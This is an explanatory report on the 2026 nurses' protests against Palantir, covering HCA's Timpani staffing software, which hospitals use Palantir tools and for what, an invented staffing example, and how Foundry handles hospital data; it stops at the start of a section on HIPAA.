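# Palantir's hospital operations and staffing software and the nurses' protests of August 2026

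## The protests of August 2026 and how hospitals staff a shift

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that sells data and artificial intelligence systems to government agencies and businesses, including hospitals. On 27 August 2026, members of National Nurses United (NNU), the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, protested in eight cities to demand that hospitals stop dealing with the company. They say, among other things, that Palantir's software now makes decisions that nurses should make, above all how many nurses work on a unit, and that units are left understaffed. HCA Healthcare, the hospital company at the centre of that complaint, rejects it. Nancy Lindell, a spokesperson for HCA's Mission Health system in North Carolina, called the software "a resource used by nurses and nurse leaders" that "does not independently make scheduling decisions" (Cardinal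 & Pine, *Asheville nurses protest AI software at NC’s Mission Hospital*, 2026).

National Nurses United (NNU) has more than 225,000 members. One of its affiliates represents over 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals in seven states, according to NNU's *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026), so the union negotiates with HCA as well as protesting against it. For years before the dispute involved Palantir, the union had accused HCA of cutting staff.

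HCA, the largest for-profit hospital operator in the United States, worked with Palantir to develop a scheduling and staffing program called Timpani. When the nurses talk about software and short staffing, they mean Timpani. Other hospitals use Palantir's software for other jobs, such as managing beds or contesting insurance denials.

Peter Thiel, Joe Lonsdale and others founded Palantir in 2003, and Alex Karp runs it. The company is best known for its government work, which includes operating ELITE, an app that shows Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents the addresses of noncitizens who may be subject to deportation. In July 2026, NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reported that ICE had given the company records from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Palantir said the records had been purged.

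### The protests of 27 August

The eight cities were Palo Alto, Los Angeles, Chicago, Washington, Portland (Maine), Asheville, Austin and New Orleans. In an advance notice, *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*, National Nurses United called the day its largest coordinated action against the company so far. The demand in every city was that hospitals and elected officials immediately cut ties with Palantir.

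Nurses stopped traffic and set out 50 pairs of baby shoes in the road, one pair for every ten babies whom federal agents had detained since President Trump returned to office. They carried red umbrellas painted with eyes to show that they were watching Palantir. In its own account of the day, *Nurses hold nationwide civil disobedience actions to demand ‘Palantir Out!’*, the union National Nurses United put the number of nurses who took part across all eight cities at "hundreds."

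Several of the protest sites had no direct connection with hospital software. *Nurses protest nationwide against Palantir, citing ICE surveillance and hospital automation* (Harrison, 2026), published by the left-wing news site People's World, reports that nurses in Chicago rallied outside the Cook County Pension Board, which has invested millions of dollars of nurses' pension money in Palantir, and blocked West Madison Street for about 15 minutes. In Asheville, nurses blocked Broadway Street downtown for several minutes. HCA owns Mission Hospital there, but Lindell says that Mission does not use Timpani. Rebecca Speas, a nurse in Mission's cardiac unit, said that the hospital had told her and her colleagues the same, and that they wanted to keep it that way. She added that the Timpani name appears in error messages from HCA Inspire, the staff app that Mission does use. Lindell describes Inspire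 as a separate application, but the union treats it and Timpani as one product.

In Austin, several dozen protesters marched down South Congress Avenue, blocking lanes, to the offices of the venture capital firm 8VC. In *Nurses in Austin join nationwide protest against AI firm Palantir's role* (2026), a report by the local public radio station KUT carried by KWBU, NNU member Monica Gonzalez explained that they chose the site because Lonsdale, the Palantir co-founder, is also a co-founder and managing partner of 8VC. After the speeches, another 8VC co-founder, Jake Medwell, came out of the building and told the protesters to do their research. "8VC has nothing to do with Palantir," he said, though he acknowledged that one of his partners had started Palantir years ago. The choice of site is not evidence of a link between 8VC and the way HCA staffs its hospitals, and Gonzalez didn't allege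 one.

Washington is the best known of the eight. Medicare4All's sign-up page, *Join union nurses’ Palantir Out Day of Action in Washington D.C*, listed a meeting point at 950 Wisconsin Avenue NW at 11:45 and a rally at M Street and Thomas Jefferson Street, in Georgetown, at 12:15. A year earlier, Our Revolution, a progressive campaign group, had chosen 1025 Thomas Jefferson Street NW for the Washington leg of a series of protests at Palantir offices and other "sites of power". Palantir's Washington office was therefore probably the target in 2026 too, though this is an inference from two protest notices rather than a news report of a protest there.

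Nurses and their allies marched in Washington that day. A union photograph at the top of *'Purge Palantir!'* (Alvarez, 2026), a podcast page from The Real News Network, shows them marching, and NNU lists Washington among the places where its members stopped traffic. April Ma spoke for Local 197-TRU of the United Electrical workers' union (UE) at the rally. According to the union's news pages (UE, 2026), she objected that locking up, punishing and watching working-class people had taken priority over marginalised patients. Carl Rosen, UE's retired president, joined the protest. NNU's account has no separate turnout figure for Washington.

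The local radio report *D.C. area nurses join nationwide protests over sharing of health data* (WAMU, 2026) summarised the case made by nurses at the Washington protest as an objection to ICE using Medicaid records, with Palantir's help, to track down immigrants. That fairly reflects the day as a whole, because immigration enforcement was the main message on 27 August and staffing was a distant second. Only two of the roughly twenty paragraphs in the union's account, both near the end, deal with scheduling and staffing at HCA. Two more concern Palantir's share of the hospital market and its contract in Maine. Most of the rest is about detained children, federal contracts, cuts to Medicaid and the war in Gaza. Jamie Brown, NNU's president, is quoted twice and does not mention hospital software either time.

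Staffing did come up at the protests. Gonzalez said in Austin that Timpani sometimes leaves nurses short-staffed, and Speas said in Asheville that it often recommends "a skeleton crew". A Chicago nurse told Harrison that executives were rushing to replace clinical judgment with untested technology, but she used almost the exact words of the union's press release, so her remark is hard to count as separate testimony. A nurse could also have joined any of these marches because of ICE alone, so the size of the crowds is poor evidence of how many nurses object to the software they work with.

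### The campaign from February to December

The balance between the two subjects shifted from one event to the next, depending mostly on whom the union was addressing.

National Nurses United called a candlelight vigil for 5 February near Palantir's campus in Palo Alto, in memory of Alex Pretti, a nurse whom federal immigration agents had killed in Minneapolis. In the announcement, *Nurses, community allies to highlight connection between ICE violence and Palantir*, the union briefly discussed Timpani, writing that nurses found its schedules "unsustainable and faulty". In March the campaign turned to politicians. On 18 March the union announced that Ro Khanna, a California congressman, had given up $49,000 in contributions from Palantir and would refuse any more. It then called an action for 26 March at the district office of Sara Jacobs, another California representative.

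The protest that NNU called for 18 April in Nashville was much more about nursing. It was set at a gala at the Frist Art Museum, which is named after the family behind HCA. Valerie Jean, a nurse at an HCA hospital in Florida, accused the company of using AI "to justify further staffing cuts" and said the remedy for short staffing was to hire more nurses. The union also claimed there, as it has since, that Timpani moves staffing decisions from a hospital's own managers to a central office in Nashville. That could be true even if the software itself made no decisions.

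In Portland, Maine, the nurses' objections had little to do with staffing. At a press conference on 1 May, nurses from Maine Medical Center objected to what one of them called a "secret contract" between Palantir and the hospital's owner, MaineHealth, and worried about patients' personal data, as Bangor Daily News (2026) reported. MaineHealth refused to drop the company in a letter of 13 July, according to National Nurses United's *MaineHealth management refuses to cut ties with Palantir*. On 22 July, MaineHealth (2026) said publicly that it used the product only to find patterns in insurers' denials and challenge them. The nurses went ahead with a second press conference the next day, but by then they too were describing the contract as one for dealing with insurance companies. Their remaining objections were that executives would not release its terms and that a hospital should not do business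 with a company that works for ICE, according to O'Brien's *Tell MaineHealth to End Its Contract with Palantir*, written for the state's labour federation.

The largest single crowd gathered on 30 September, when nurses attending their union's convention in San Francisco marched from the Marriott Marquis hotel to the ICE building at 630 Sansome Street. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of NNU's California affiliate, estimated that 1,500 people marched, nearly everyone at the convention. Gazetteer SF's *Nurses union takes to Market Street to demand ‘Palantir out!’* (2026) reported "hundreds". Many of the nurses interviewed for the article weren't sure whether their own hospital used Palantir, but they expected that most hospitals soon would.

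WGCU, a public radio station in southwest Florida, reported in *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) that nurses from HCA hospitals across the country planned another protest against the company, in Tampa on 2 December, to demand that it end its Palantir contracts. The nurses said the software's purpose was to cut staffing.

### From the monthly schedule to the night shift

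The two sides often fail to answer each other because they are talking about different decisions. Gonzalez complained in Austin about "patient assignments" and "staffing", while Lindell's denial was about "scheduling". In a hospital these are three separate jobs, usually done by different people at different times, and a unit can make mistakes in any of them.

The schedule is the plan, usually made weeks ahead, of which nurse works which shift. Staffing means deciding, shortly before or during a shift, how many nurses each unit gets. Patient assignment means deciding which nurse on the unit cares for which patients. The example below shows how each step leads to the next on an ordinary medical unit. The unit is invented and its numbers are round, but the sequence is common in American hospitals.

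The unit has 30 beds for adults with conditions such as pneumonia or heart failure, and its nurses work twelve-hour shifts that change at seven in the morning and seven in the evening. In the middle of September the nurse manager makes the schedule for October. She starts from the census, the number of patients on the unit at a given time, which at this time of year is usually about 28. Then she looks at the hospital's staffing grid, a table that sets the number of nurses for each census level. For nights it reads:

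| Patients on the unit | Nurses caring for patients |
|---|---|
| 16 to 20 | 4 |
| 21 to 25 | 5 |
| 26 to 30 | 6 |

The grid is based on a nurse-to-patient ratio of 1:5, meaning that no nurse should have more than five patients. The manager plans for six nurses every night, plus a charge nurse (HCA's title is clinical nurse coordinator), who runs the unit during the shift and on this unit takes no patients of her own. Seven nurses on seven nights make 49 shifts a week. A full-time nurse works three, so the manager needs 17 nurses for the nights alone, even if nobody is ill or on holiday. If she has only 15, the October schedule will have unfilled shifts when she posts it.

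She also has to watch the skill mix, the combination of licences, experience and specialised training among the nurses on a shift. Six nurses who all graduated in June would satisfy the grid, but their inexperience would worry any manager. Speas's other complaint in Asheville was that Timpani fails to consider nurses' different specialised training.

On a Tuesday in October, for example, the unit's schedule is full, with six nurses and a charge nurse due at seven in the evening. At three in the afternoon, the hospital's staffing office reviews every unit for the coming night. This unit has 27 patients. The office expects four to go home before the evening and two to come up from the emergency department, which would leave 25. The grid allows five nurses for 25 patients, so the sixth is surplus. The office could cancel her shift or keep her at home on call, but a surgical unit is short that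 night, so the office floats her, meaning it sends her to work on a unit other than her own.

By seven o'clock the unit has two more patients than forecast. One of the four patients is still waiting for a ride home, and the emergency department has sent up three people instead of two. The census is 27 and there are five nurses, so three of them will have five patients each and two will have six. The schedule was right for the forecast, which fell just below a step in the hospital's own grid. The two extra patients put the census above that step, so the unit is one nurse short.

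Managers often track the same thing as hours per patient day, the nursing hours worked in 24 hours divided by the number of patients. Suppose the day shift had six nurses and the census stayed at 27 throughout. Excluding charge nurses, those six and the five on at night would work 132 hours in 12-hour shifts, or about 4.9 hours per patient. A sixth nurse at night would have raised that to 5.3, adding about 27 minutes of nursing for each patient.

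Whether the unit counts as "short-staffed" depends on the hospital's grid. A leaner grid, built on one nurse for every six patients, would call for five nurses at any census from 25 to 30. With the same five nurses and 27 patients, the hospital could then truthfully report that it had met its grid, even though the nurses would have just as much to do.

The grid also doesn't account for acuity, which is how much nursing care a patient's condition demands. The man waiting for his ride needs almost nothing, while a woman who came up at six with worsening pneumonia may need a nurse at her bedside every hour until morning, but the grid counts each of them as one patient.

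The charge nurse has to make up for this in the patient assignment. She gives the woman with pneumonia to an experienced nurse and keeps that nurse at five patients. One of the five nurses graduated in June, so she gets five of the more stable patients. Another patient is due a chemotherapy drug that only one nurse on the shift is trained to give, so that nurse takes him. The two nurses with six patients get those who are likely to sleep. The charge nurse also calls the staffing office to ask for her sixth nurse back. If the office has nobody to send, she can take a few patients herself, which brings the average down to 4.5 per nurse, but then no one is free to help when a patient suddenly gets worse. At seven the day nurses go through their patients one by one with the night nurses, who then take over.

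## Which hospitals use Palantir software and what they use it for

Palantir sells hospitals several products, and few customers buy the same set, so a hospital can use Palantir software without using it for nurses' schedules. Palantir's *AI for Hospitals* (2025), a set of slides for a conference at the University of Texas, lists capacity management, staffing and scheduling, billing, clinical research and data analysis. Hospitals usually run these tools on Foundry, Palantir's platform for joining an organisation's data and building applications on them. Some also use AIP, its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to the data and actions in Foundry.

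Some customers have said much more than others about what they bought. Cleveland Clinic, Tampa General Hospital (2024) and MaineHealth have described their use on their own websites. HCA's account is an article in its company magazine, *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025). The latest count of its hospitals comes from a Wired investigation, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Nurses Say HCA's Palantir-Built Scheduling AI Is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). Nebraska Medicine and Palantir announced their deal jointly, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Nebraska Medicine inks multimillion-dollar AI deal* (2024) gives the terms. The evidence for Mount Sinai, in New York, is a talk one of its executives gave at a Palantir event, which DailyPalantir, a newsletter for investors, quoted in January 2024.

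The other three entries in the table come from campaigners. *Palantir in Healthcare* (2026), a factsheet by Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee, is the source for Lifepoint Health, a national hospital chain, and NYC Health + Hospitals, New York City's public system. Both groups want hospitals to drop Palantir. The source for Cone Health, in North Carolina, is Medicare4All's petition *Take action*.

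| Customer | What it uses the software for | Start | Extent | Status in late 2026 | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCA Healthcare | Scheduling and staffing nurses (Timpani) | January 2023 | About 130 of 190 locations | In use | HCA Healthcare; Bot Mutiny |
| Cleveland Clinic | Forecasting patient numbers; managing beds, staffing and operating rooms | 2021 | Three active modules | Probably in use; ten-year deal from 2023 | Cleveland Clinic |
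| Tampa General | Placing patients in beds, allocating staff, monitoring sepsis | 2021 | More than a dozen uses by June 2024 | In use in June 2026 | Tampa General Hospital |
| Mount Sinai | Shortening hospital stays | By January 2024 | One department of one hospital at first; later extent unknown | On campaigners' list in June 2026 | DailyPalantir |
| Nebraska Medicine | Forecasting beds, managing supplies, recommending staffing, appealing insurance denials | January 2024 | Five-year deal signed in September 2024 | Probably in use | Becker's Hospital Review |
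| MaineHealth | Contesting insurance denials | 2025 or earlier | One function, by its own account | In use in July 2026 | MaineHealth |
| Lifepoint Health | Joining data across hospitals, detecting sepsis | Unknown | Unknown | On campaigners' list in June 2026 | **Campaigners only** |
| Cone Health | Staffing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | **Campaigners only** |
| NYC Health + Hospitals | Billing Medicaid | Unknown | Unknown | Dropped Palantir in March 2026 | **Campaigners only**, citing The Intercept |

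The table is incomplete. In February 2025 Palantir said it had added more than 20 healthcare customers since its first two, according to MedCity News' *How Tampa General Hospital’s Partnership with Palantir Is Shortening Its Innovation Timelines* (2025). Not all of them run hospitals. The factsheet also lists Option Care Health, which provides infusions at home, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals.

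### Beds, patient flow and staffing

Those first two customers were Tampa General and Cleveland Clinic, and both began in the summer of 2021. CNBC reported in June 2023 that Palantir sent a team of four, which had about twelve weeks to build something useful in Tampa and eight in Cleveland. The team shadowed doctors and nurses, sometimes overnight, and found staff planning on spreadsheets, paper and whiteboards. It started with patient flow in Cleveland, especially discharging patients sooner, and with staffing in Tampa. Both hospitals had both problems, so Palantir combined the work into one product, Palantir for Hospital Operations.

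Tampa General has used Palantir software for staffing as well as bed management. Its first Palantir tool helped nursing managers find staff available to take a shift, and the hospital's chief medical officer, Peggy Duggan, told CNBC that nurse leaders "love it". A year later, the hospital still listed staffing allocation alongside bed placement. It seems to have kept the software since. TechSpot's *A Florida hospital is using Palantir to catch sepsis earlier* (2026) describes a monitoring system dating from August 2022, and Palantir had built one for Tampa General by the time CNBC visited.

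Cleveland Clinic launched its system, called Virtual Command Center, in March 2023. It covers staffing, operating-room schedules, beds and expected patients. Three modules were active when the clinic described it. One, Hospital 360, shows the current census and forecasts how much room each hospital will have. Rohit Chandra, the clinic's chief digital officer, said the technology lets the clinic "automate and optimize all these decisions", a bolder claim than HCA makes about Timpani. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee report that the deal lasts ten years, citing a joint announcement from January 2023.

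Nebraska Medicine bought the widest mix of Palantir software. It started in January 2024 and had its first new workflow in use in less than six weeks, according to the joint announcement carried by Medical Design & Development. By the time it signed its five-year deal that September, it had sent insurers more than 1,200 appeal letters drafted by the software.

At least three hospital companies besides HCA use Palantir's software for nurse staffing to some degree, although the union's specific complaints about schedules all concern HCA.

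The extent of Mount Sinai's use is harder to judge. Its senior vice president of clinical operations said that the software had cut patients' stays by a day and a half, which freed about 20 beds a month. She added that this was one department in one hospital, "one small test of change", and that she hoped to extend it to the rest of the system within weeks. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee repeat the day-and-a-half figure without mentioning that it came from a single department, and they introduce Mount Sinai as a system of seven hospitals. Mount Sinai may well have expanded its use since then, but the 2024 result does not show how many of those hospitals use the software now.

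The evidence that Lifepoint uses Palantir software is even weaker. The two groups write that it uses Foundry to connect data across its hospitals and to detect sepsis, but their only reference is an article by Evidence.care, another health technology company. The evidence for Cone Health is weaker than that. The petition accuses Cone Health of automating "unsafe staffing" with Palantir's help but gives no document, date or product name, so Cone Health shouldn't count as a confirmed user of Palantir staffing software.

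### How far Timpani has spread at HCA

HCA and Palantir began working together in January 2023, and HCA launched Timpani at nine sites that year. That summer, HCA planned to add five hospitals in August and reach 40 by March 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses’ schedules*. It seems to have beaten that target, or at least come close. HealthTrust's *Leveraging data & technology for transformative healthcare solutions*, an undated article from a company that buys supplies for hospitals, reports that Timpani was in 50 HCA hospitals, with more to come in 2024.

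In April 2025 HCA wrote that about 7,000 of its staff used Timpani each day and that it expected to have Timpani at more than 100 sites by the end of the year.

The next figure is lower than that forecast. In *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, an undated American Medical Association article that is probably from 2026, Justice counted "nearly 80" of almost 190 hospitals. Wired then reported roughly 130 of 190 locations in October 2026. If both counts were current when they appeared, HCA missed its 2025 forecast and then added about 50 hospitals within months. More likely, the figure of 80 was already old. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee gave a similar number, "over 80", in June 2026, citing articles from July 2023 and May 2024. If so, HCA went from nine sites to 50, then about 80, then 130, at a fairly steady pace. This explanation is a guess,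 and the figure of 130 comes from a secondhand summary, but 130 fits HCA's forecast much better than 80 does.

These figures are counts of hospitals, sites or locations, not of the nurses whose schedules Timpani produces. A hospital counts as one whether Timpani covers every unit or only a few. In April 2025 HCA was still extending the software to emergency departments, so some hospitals already in the count must have had units without it.

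Accounts also differ on who made Timpani. Justice describes it as "developed internally", while HealthTrust names Palantir as HCA's partner in developing it. These descriptions are partly compatible, since HCA's staff contributed much of the design and Timpani runs on Palantir's Foundry, but the American Medical Association's article does not mention Palantir's involvement.

### The 19 hospitals where the union represents nurses

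Neither HCA nor the union seems to have published a list showing which of the union's 19 HCA hospitals use Timpani. This matters because a nurse's experience of short staffing is evidence about the software only if her hospital has it.

There is public information on two of the hospitals. Mission Hospital in Asheville does not use Timpani, according to its spokesperson. Amber Retzloff, a critical care nurse in Florida and a leader in the union, told Wired that her hospital had adopted it nearly two years earlier, or around the end of 2024. Bot Mutiny's summary does not name her hospital, but it is presumably one of the 19. Five nurses at other HCA locations made similar complaints to Wired. It isn't clear how many of them work at unionized hospitals.

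HCA's magazine names a few more users, including TriStar Hendersonville in Tennessee and UCF Lake Nona in Florida, where HCA tests new technology. The magazine doesn't discuss unions. Valerie Jean, who spoke for the nurses before the Nashville protest in April, works at HCA Florida Fawcett Hospital. She criticised HCA's use of AI in general terms and did not say whether Fawcett had Timpani.

If the 19 hospitals followed the company-wide rate of 130 in 190, about 13 of them would be using Timpani. The actual number could differ, because HCA introduced the software in waves and may have started in regions with few or many union members. For 17 of the 19, the public record does not clearly show whether the hospital uses it.

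### Timpani and HCA Inspire

National Nurses United says in its press releases that Timpani is "otherwise known as HCA Inspire". Nurses at Mission Hospital use Inspire, so the union's claim would mean that Mission uses Timpani. Mission's spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, denied to the Asheville Citizen Times that Timpani and Inspire are the same and that Mission uses Timpani. Cardinal & Pine republished the article.

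Timpani is a scheduling and staffing program, and Inspire is the app through which staff reach it on their phones. HCA's magazine article, published more than a year before the protests, describes Timpani Mobile, the phone version of Timpani, as living "on the HCA Inspire App". The union is therefore wrong to treat the names as interchangeable, but the scheduling software and the app would look like the same thing to a nurse at a hospital like TriStar Hendersonville. Kalli Lynch, who coordinates nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit there, told the magazine that she uses Inspire to see who is working with her, request time off and pick up extra shifts.

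At hospitals that have both programs, one is embedded in the other, so Lindell's description of Inspire as a separate application is also slightly oversimplified.

The magazine article shows that Inspire can carry Timpani, but not that it does so everywhere, so it doesn't establish whether Mission has both. If the Timpani name appears in Mission's error messages, as the cardiac nurse Rebecca Speas says, then the hospital's copy of the app contains at least some trace of Timpani. But companies commonly give every site the same app and switch features on or off for each one, so the name could appear at a hospital where Timpani has never produced a schedule. Speas didn't claim that Mission was using Timpani.

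Mission probably did not use Timpani in August 2026, so when Speas complained that Timpani recommended "a skeleton crew", she was probably relaying what happens at other HCA hospitals rather than describing her own unit.

### Insurance denials in Maine and billing in New York

The dispute in Maine is about a different kind of software, which checks insurers' payment denials against the insurers' own policies. MaineHealth said in its July statement that the tool had helped overturn denials for thousands of patients and that the tool's role "is limited to this one function".

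The nurses' union, National Nurses United, does not really contradict this. In its July announcement, it described the contract as one to "automate communications with insurance companies", in place since as early as 2025. Neither side claims that Palantir's software schedules nurses in Maine or decides how many of them work on a unit. The union was less clear about this in its national press release in August, where it named MaineHealth as another Palantir customer directly after blaming the company's software for worsening the staffing crisis.

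The nurses' complaint that executives won't release the contract is reasonable, since without it nobody outside MaineHealth can check its price, its length or whether it allows other uses. MaineHealth also said that it was continuously evaluating AI products, so it could buy more. But a hospital can have many reasons to keep a supplier's contract private, and the secrecy is not evidence that the contract covers a staffing tool.

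NYC Health + Hospitals paid Palantir millions of dollars for software that scanned the notes in patients' records to improve its Medicaid billing. Because the hospital system is a public body, researchers at the American Friends Service Committee were able to get the contract under public-records law. The Intercept reported the deal in February 2026, and residents testified against it at a city council committee. In March the hospital system dropped Palantir, though it may have done so by not renewing the contract rather than by cancelling it.

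NYC Health + Hospitals is the only customer in the table known to have left Palantir. Its departure may encourage the nurses, but it has little bearing on Timpani, because the New York software handled billing and the campaign against it was about patients' data and ICE.

HCA, where nurses planned another protest for December, has given no sign of following.

### The claim about a fifth of hospital beds

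National Nurses United wrote in August that Palantir "manages more than one-fifth of U.S. hospital beds". The number originally came from Palantir, which has published several like it:

| Date | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 13% of beds | Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer |
| August 2024 | 21% of beds | An unnamed Palantir executive |
| February 2025 | More than 30% of providers, "by beds" | A Palantir spokesperson |

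Sankar said in the CNBC interview that "we're at 13% of beds in the U.S." It is less clear which executive gave the 21% figure. In April 2026 National Nurses United attributed it to an unnamed "Palantir executive" and dated it to August 2024. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee credit "company executives" and cite an April 2025 Forbes article about a lawsuit Palantir had brought against a start-up. By August 2026 the union was stating the company's two-year-old sales claim as fact, without a date or attribution.

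Palantir has not explained how it counts beds. It might include all of its customers' beds, or only those its software helps to fill. HCA is a useful test because it is so large, with roughly 50,000 of the little over 900,000 hospital beds in the US, or between 5% and 6%.

Sankar's 13% of the country's hospital beds would have been nearly 120,000. Timpani had only just started at nine HCA sites, which would have had about 2,400 beds in total if they were of average size for HCA. Tampa General has over 1,000 beds and Cleveland Clinic several thousand. Together, the three customers had roughly 10,000 beds at the places known to be using the software, or about 1% of the country's total. Counting every HCA bed, including those at the 170 or so hospitals without Timpani, would raise their share to around 6%. The 13% must have included customers that Palantir had not publicised, but it is still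 hard to see how it could have been that high without counting whole hospital systems.

The later growth also suggests that Palantir was counting all of its customers' beds, not just those its software manages. To get from 21% in August 2024 to more than 30% six months later, Palantir would have had to add over 80,000 beds. HCA needed more than two years to bring Timpani to about a hundred hospitals, even with the software already built. But a new contract with a large chain can add tens of thousands of beds to a customer list in a day. The spokesperson's wording suggests the same thing, since the spokesperson told MedCity News that Palantir "works with" those providers, not that it manages their beds.

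Palantir's healthcare managers have also measured the company's share of the hospital system by admissions. The Milken Institute's *Jeremy David*, a speaker's biography from 2025, states that the customers of Palantir's head of US healthcare account for more than 16% of the system "by admissions". ViVE's *Drew Goldstein*, a biography from a health technology conference, gives a figure of 17% for his colleague. A group of ordinary hospitals should have about the same share of the country's admissions as of its beds, so 16% or 17% is hard to reconcile with 30% of beds. The biographies may have been out of date, or the two measures may cover different sets of customers.

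Most of the software in the table doesn't manage beds. Timpani schedules nurses, MaineHealth's tool works on insurance claims, and New York's worked on bills. Cleveland Clinic, Tampa General and Nebraska Medicine do use Palantir's software to forecast or assign beds, but together they have perhaps 1% of the country's beds. The 21% figure shows at most that, by Palantir's own account, hospital systems with about a fifth of American beds had bought something from the company by August 2024.

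## What data the software takes in and who controls them

A hospital keeps its information in many separate programs. The electronic health record holds diagnoses and doctors' orders. Another program may track beds, while time clocks, payroll and staff licences often have their own. Foundry joins the data from these programs. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* divides the platform into a data layer, which holds tables, and an object layer, which the company calls the ontology.

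### How Foundry connects to a hospital's systems

Hospital programs commonly exchange patient information in a standard format called HL7. When a patient arrives, changes beds or leaves, the record system sends an admission, discharge and transfer (ADT) message. According to *Storing HL7 Admission, Discharge, Transfer (ADT) Data in the Packaged EHR Data*, a guide from another software company, Salesforce, these messages cover the patient's identity, next of kin, visits, insurers and allergies. A hospital that only wants to know when a bed is free will therefore receive much more data than it needs, unless its developers filter the messages.

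Developers also have to build the connection. Palantir's *Welcome to the “Healthcare” Category!*, a post on its developer forum, gives the example of someone writing a pipeline that turns HL7 messages with clinical results into Foundry tables. In *How to send or receive HL7 messages*, Wells asked on the same forum whether Foundry had a ready-made connector for the format. The reply recommended a general-purpose web connection instead. Two hospitals that run Foundry can therefore hold quite different data in it, depending on what their developers chose to bring in.

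The data about staff are less well documented. HCA Healthcare's *Meet the Innovators*, an undated article about the company's data scientists, names three of Timpani's inputs: staff preferences, "clinician talent profiles" and forecasts of patient numbers. The profiles presumably include licences and specialist training, since a schedule that ignored them would be unusable. HCA doesn't mention time clocks, but software that tracks how many hours each person has worked would need them or something similar.

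The ontology turns these tables into a model of the hospital. Palantir's *Core concepts* compares it to a table of data. An object type, such as "nurse", corresponds to the whole table, each nurse to a row, and properties, such as her licence or usual unit, to the columns. A link type connects two object types, such as nurses and shifts or patients and beds. An action type defines the changes that users can make. Palantir's *The Ontology system* suggests that a hospital might model its patients, nurse schedules, medical supplies and bed capacities this way.

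The links let a manager combine facts that used to sit in different programs. On the invented 30-bed unit described earlier, one patient was due a chemotherapy drug that only one nurse on the shift could give. With the right links, a manager could look up the patient, find the drug he needs and see which nurses on duty are trained to give it. This requires the model to contain information about individual patients.

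### One discharge, from the bedside to the staffing office

The case of the man on that unit who was waiting for his ride home illustrates how data move through the system. The arrangement below is invented, but Foundry's documented features would support it.

At two in the afternoon, a doctor orders a patient's discharge in the health record. The record system sends a message, a Foundry pipeline reads it, and the patient's entry in the ontology gets an expected departure time of five o'clock. The staffing office sees a forecast of 25 patients for seven o'clock, which assumes this patient will have left.

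His ride finally comes at 7:40. A nurse records his departure, the record system sends an ADT message, and the pipeline removes the link between him and his bed, which lowers the census from 27 to 26. The charge nurse then presses a button to have the bed cleaned. Palantir calls this applying an action, and it changes the bed's status in Foundry. The request also has to reach the cleaning department, which uses a different program.

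Foundry can send it there through a webhook, an automatic request to an outside system. Palantir's *Webhooks* describes two ways to set one up:

- As a "writeback", the request goes out before anything changes in Foundry. If it fails, Foundry leaves the bed's status alone and the charge nurse sees an error.
- As a "side effect", Foundry changes the bed's status first and sends the request afterwards. If the request fails, the charge nurse gets no warning.

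So with a side effect, the screen could show a bed waiting for a cleaner when nobody had called one. A writeback is safer, but the outside request can still succeed and the change in Foundry then fail. A manager's approved change to a nurse's shift could reach a payroll program by the same means, with the same risk that records in the two programs might not match.

This example doesn't need a language model, but AIP adds the option of using one. Palantir's *AIP capabilities* lists access to language models, functions and agents built on them, ways of testing their performance, and automations that run across an organisation. With AIP, a hospital could have a model read a note such as "home once his daughter finishes work" and estimate when the bed will be free. It could also let an agent take some actions. Palantir's description of the ontology says that such an agent gets its permissions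 from a human user or from a project, so the hospital decides how much an agent can do without a person approving it.

HCA describes the part of Timpani that produces schedules as "a rules-based logic algorithm", which is conventional software, although the protesters often describe Timpani as AI. HCA may use other methods for the forecasts that go into the algorithm.

### HCA's statement that Timpani does not use patient data

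According to Cardinal & Pine, Mission Health spokesperson Nancy Lindell said in August that Timpani does not "use patient data". Taken literally, her statement is hard to reconcile with HCA's own account of the software.

The first difficulty is that hospitals forecast patient numbers from counts of past and present patients, and they get those counts from patients' records. The second is maternity care. Alexa Zylstra, a data scientist who worked on Timpani for labour and delivery units, told HCA's website that her team was helping to ensure that "each patient and phase of labor" had the proper level of care. A woman in early labour may share a nurse with another patient, while a woman about to give birth usually needs a nurse to herself. To account for that difference, the software needs at least the number of women in each phase. Zylstra's colleague Grant Swigart also described models that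 estimate how much work patients will require, to "inform staffing needs", but he didn't say whether Timpani uses them.

Lindell may have meant something narrower, that Timpani does not use records of identifiable patients. The invented unit shows the difference:

| Kind of data | Example | Identifies a patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual record | The name of the man in bed 12, his diagnosis and his discharge order | Yes |
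| Total | 27 patients on the unit at seven o'clock | No |
| Forecast | 25 patients expected at seven o'clock | No |

The most likely explanation for Lindell's statement is that Timpani receives only totals and forecasts, so it depends on patient data without holding any patient's record. If so, the statement would be fair as an answer about privacy but misleading as a description of how Timpani works.

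HCA has not published enough to confirm whether the software takes in data on individual patients. The maternity feature could work from a count of women in each phase or from a list of individual women. Popular Democracy and the American Friends Service Committee also list a "Day-of Assignment Workflow" among the Palantir tools at HCA, citing a 2023 Palantir video. That tool needs only totals if it assigns nurses to units, but it needs a list of patients or occupied beds if it assigns nurses to patients.

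If Timpani receives only the number of patients, that helps HCA answer privacy concerns. But the software would then not account for acuity, just as a staffing grid does not, which would strengthen the nurses' complaint that software cannot replace their judgment.

Palantir's other hospital tools do use patient data. When Cleveland Clinic's Virtual Command Center was announced, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said it would bring together patient data, clinical procedures and available resources, Healthcare Dive reported. MaineHealth's tool for contesting insurance denials must also draw on individual patients' cases, because each denial concerns a particular patient's treatment. So Timpani, the tool at the centre of the staffing dispute, may well hold less information about patients than MaineHealth's tool does.

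### Who controls the data

The main U.S. law on this subject is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It protects health information that identifies a patient and puts duties on both the hospital and its software supplier.

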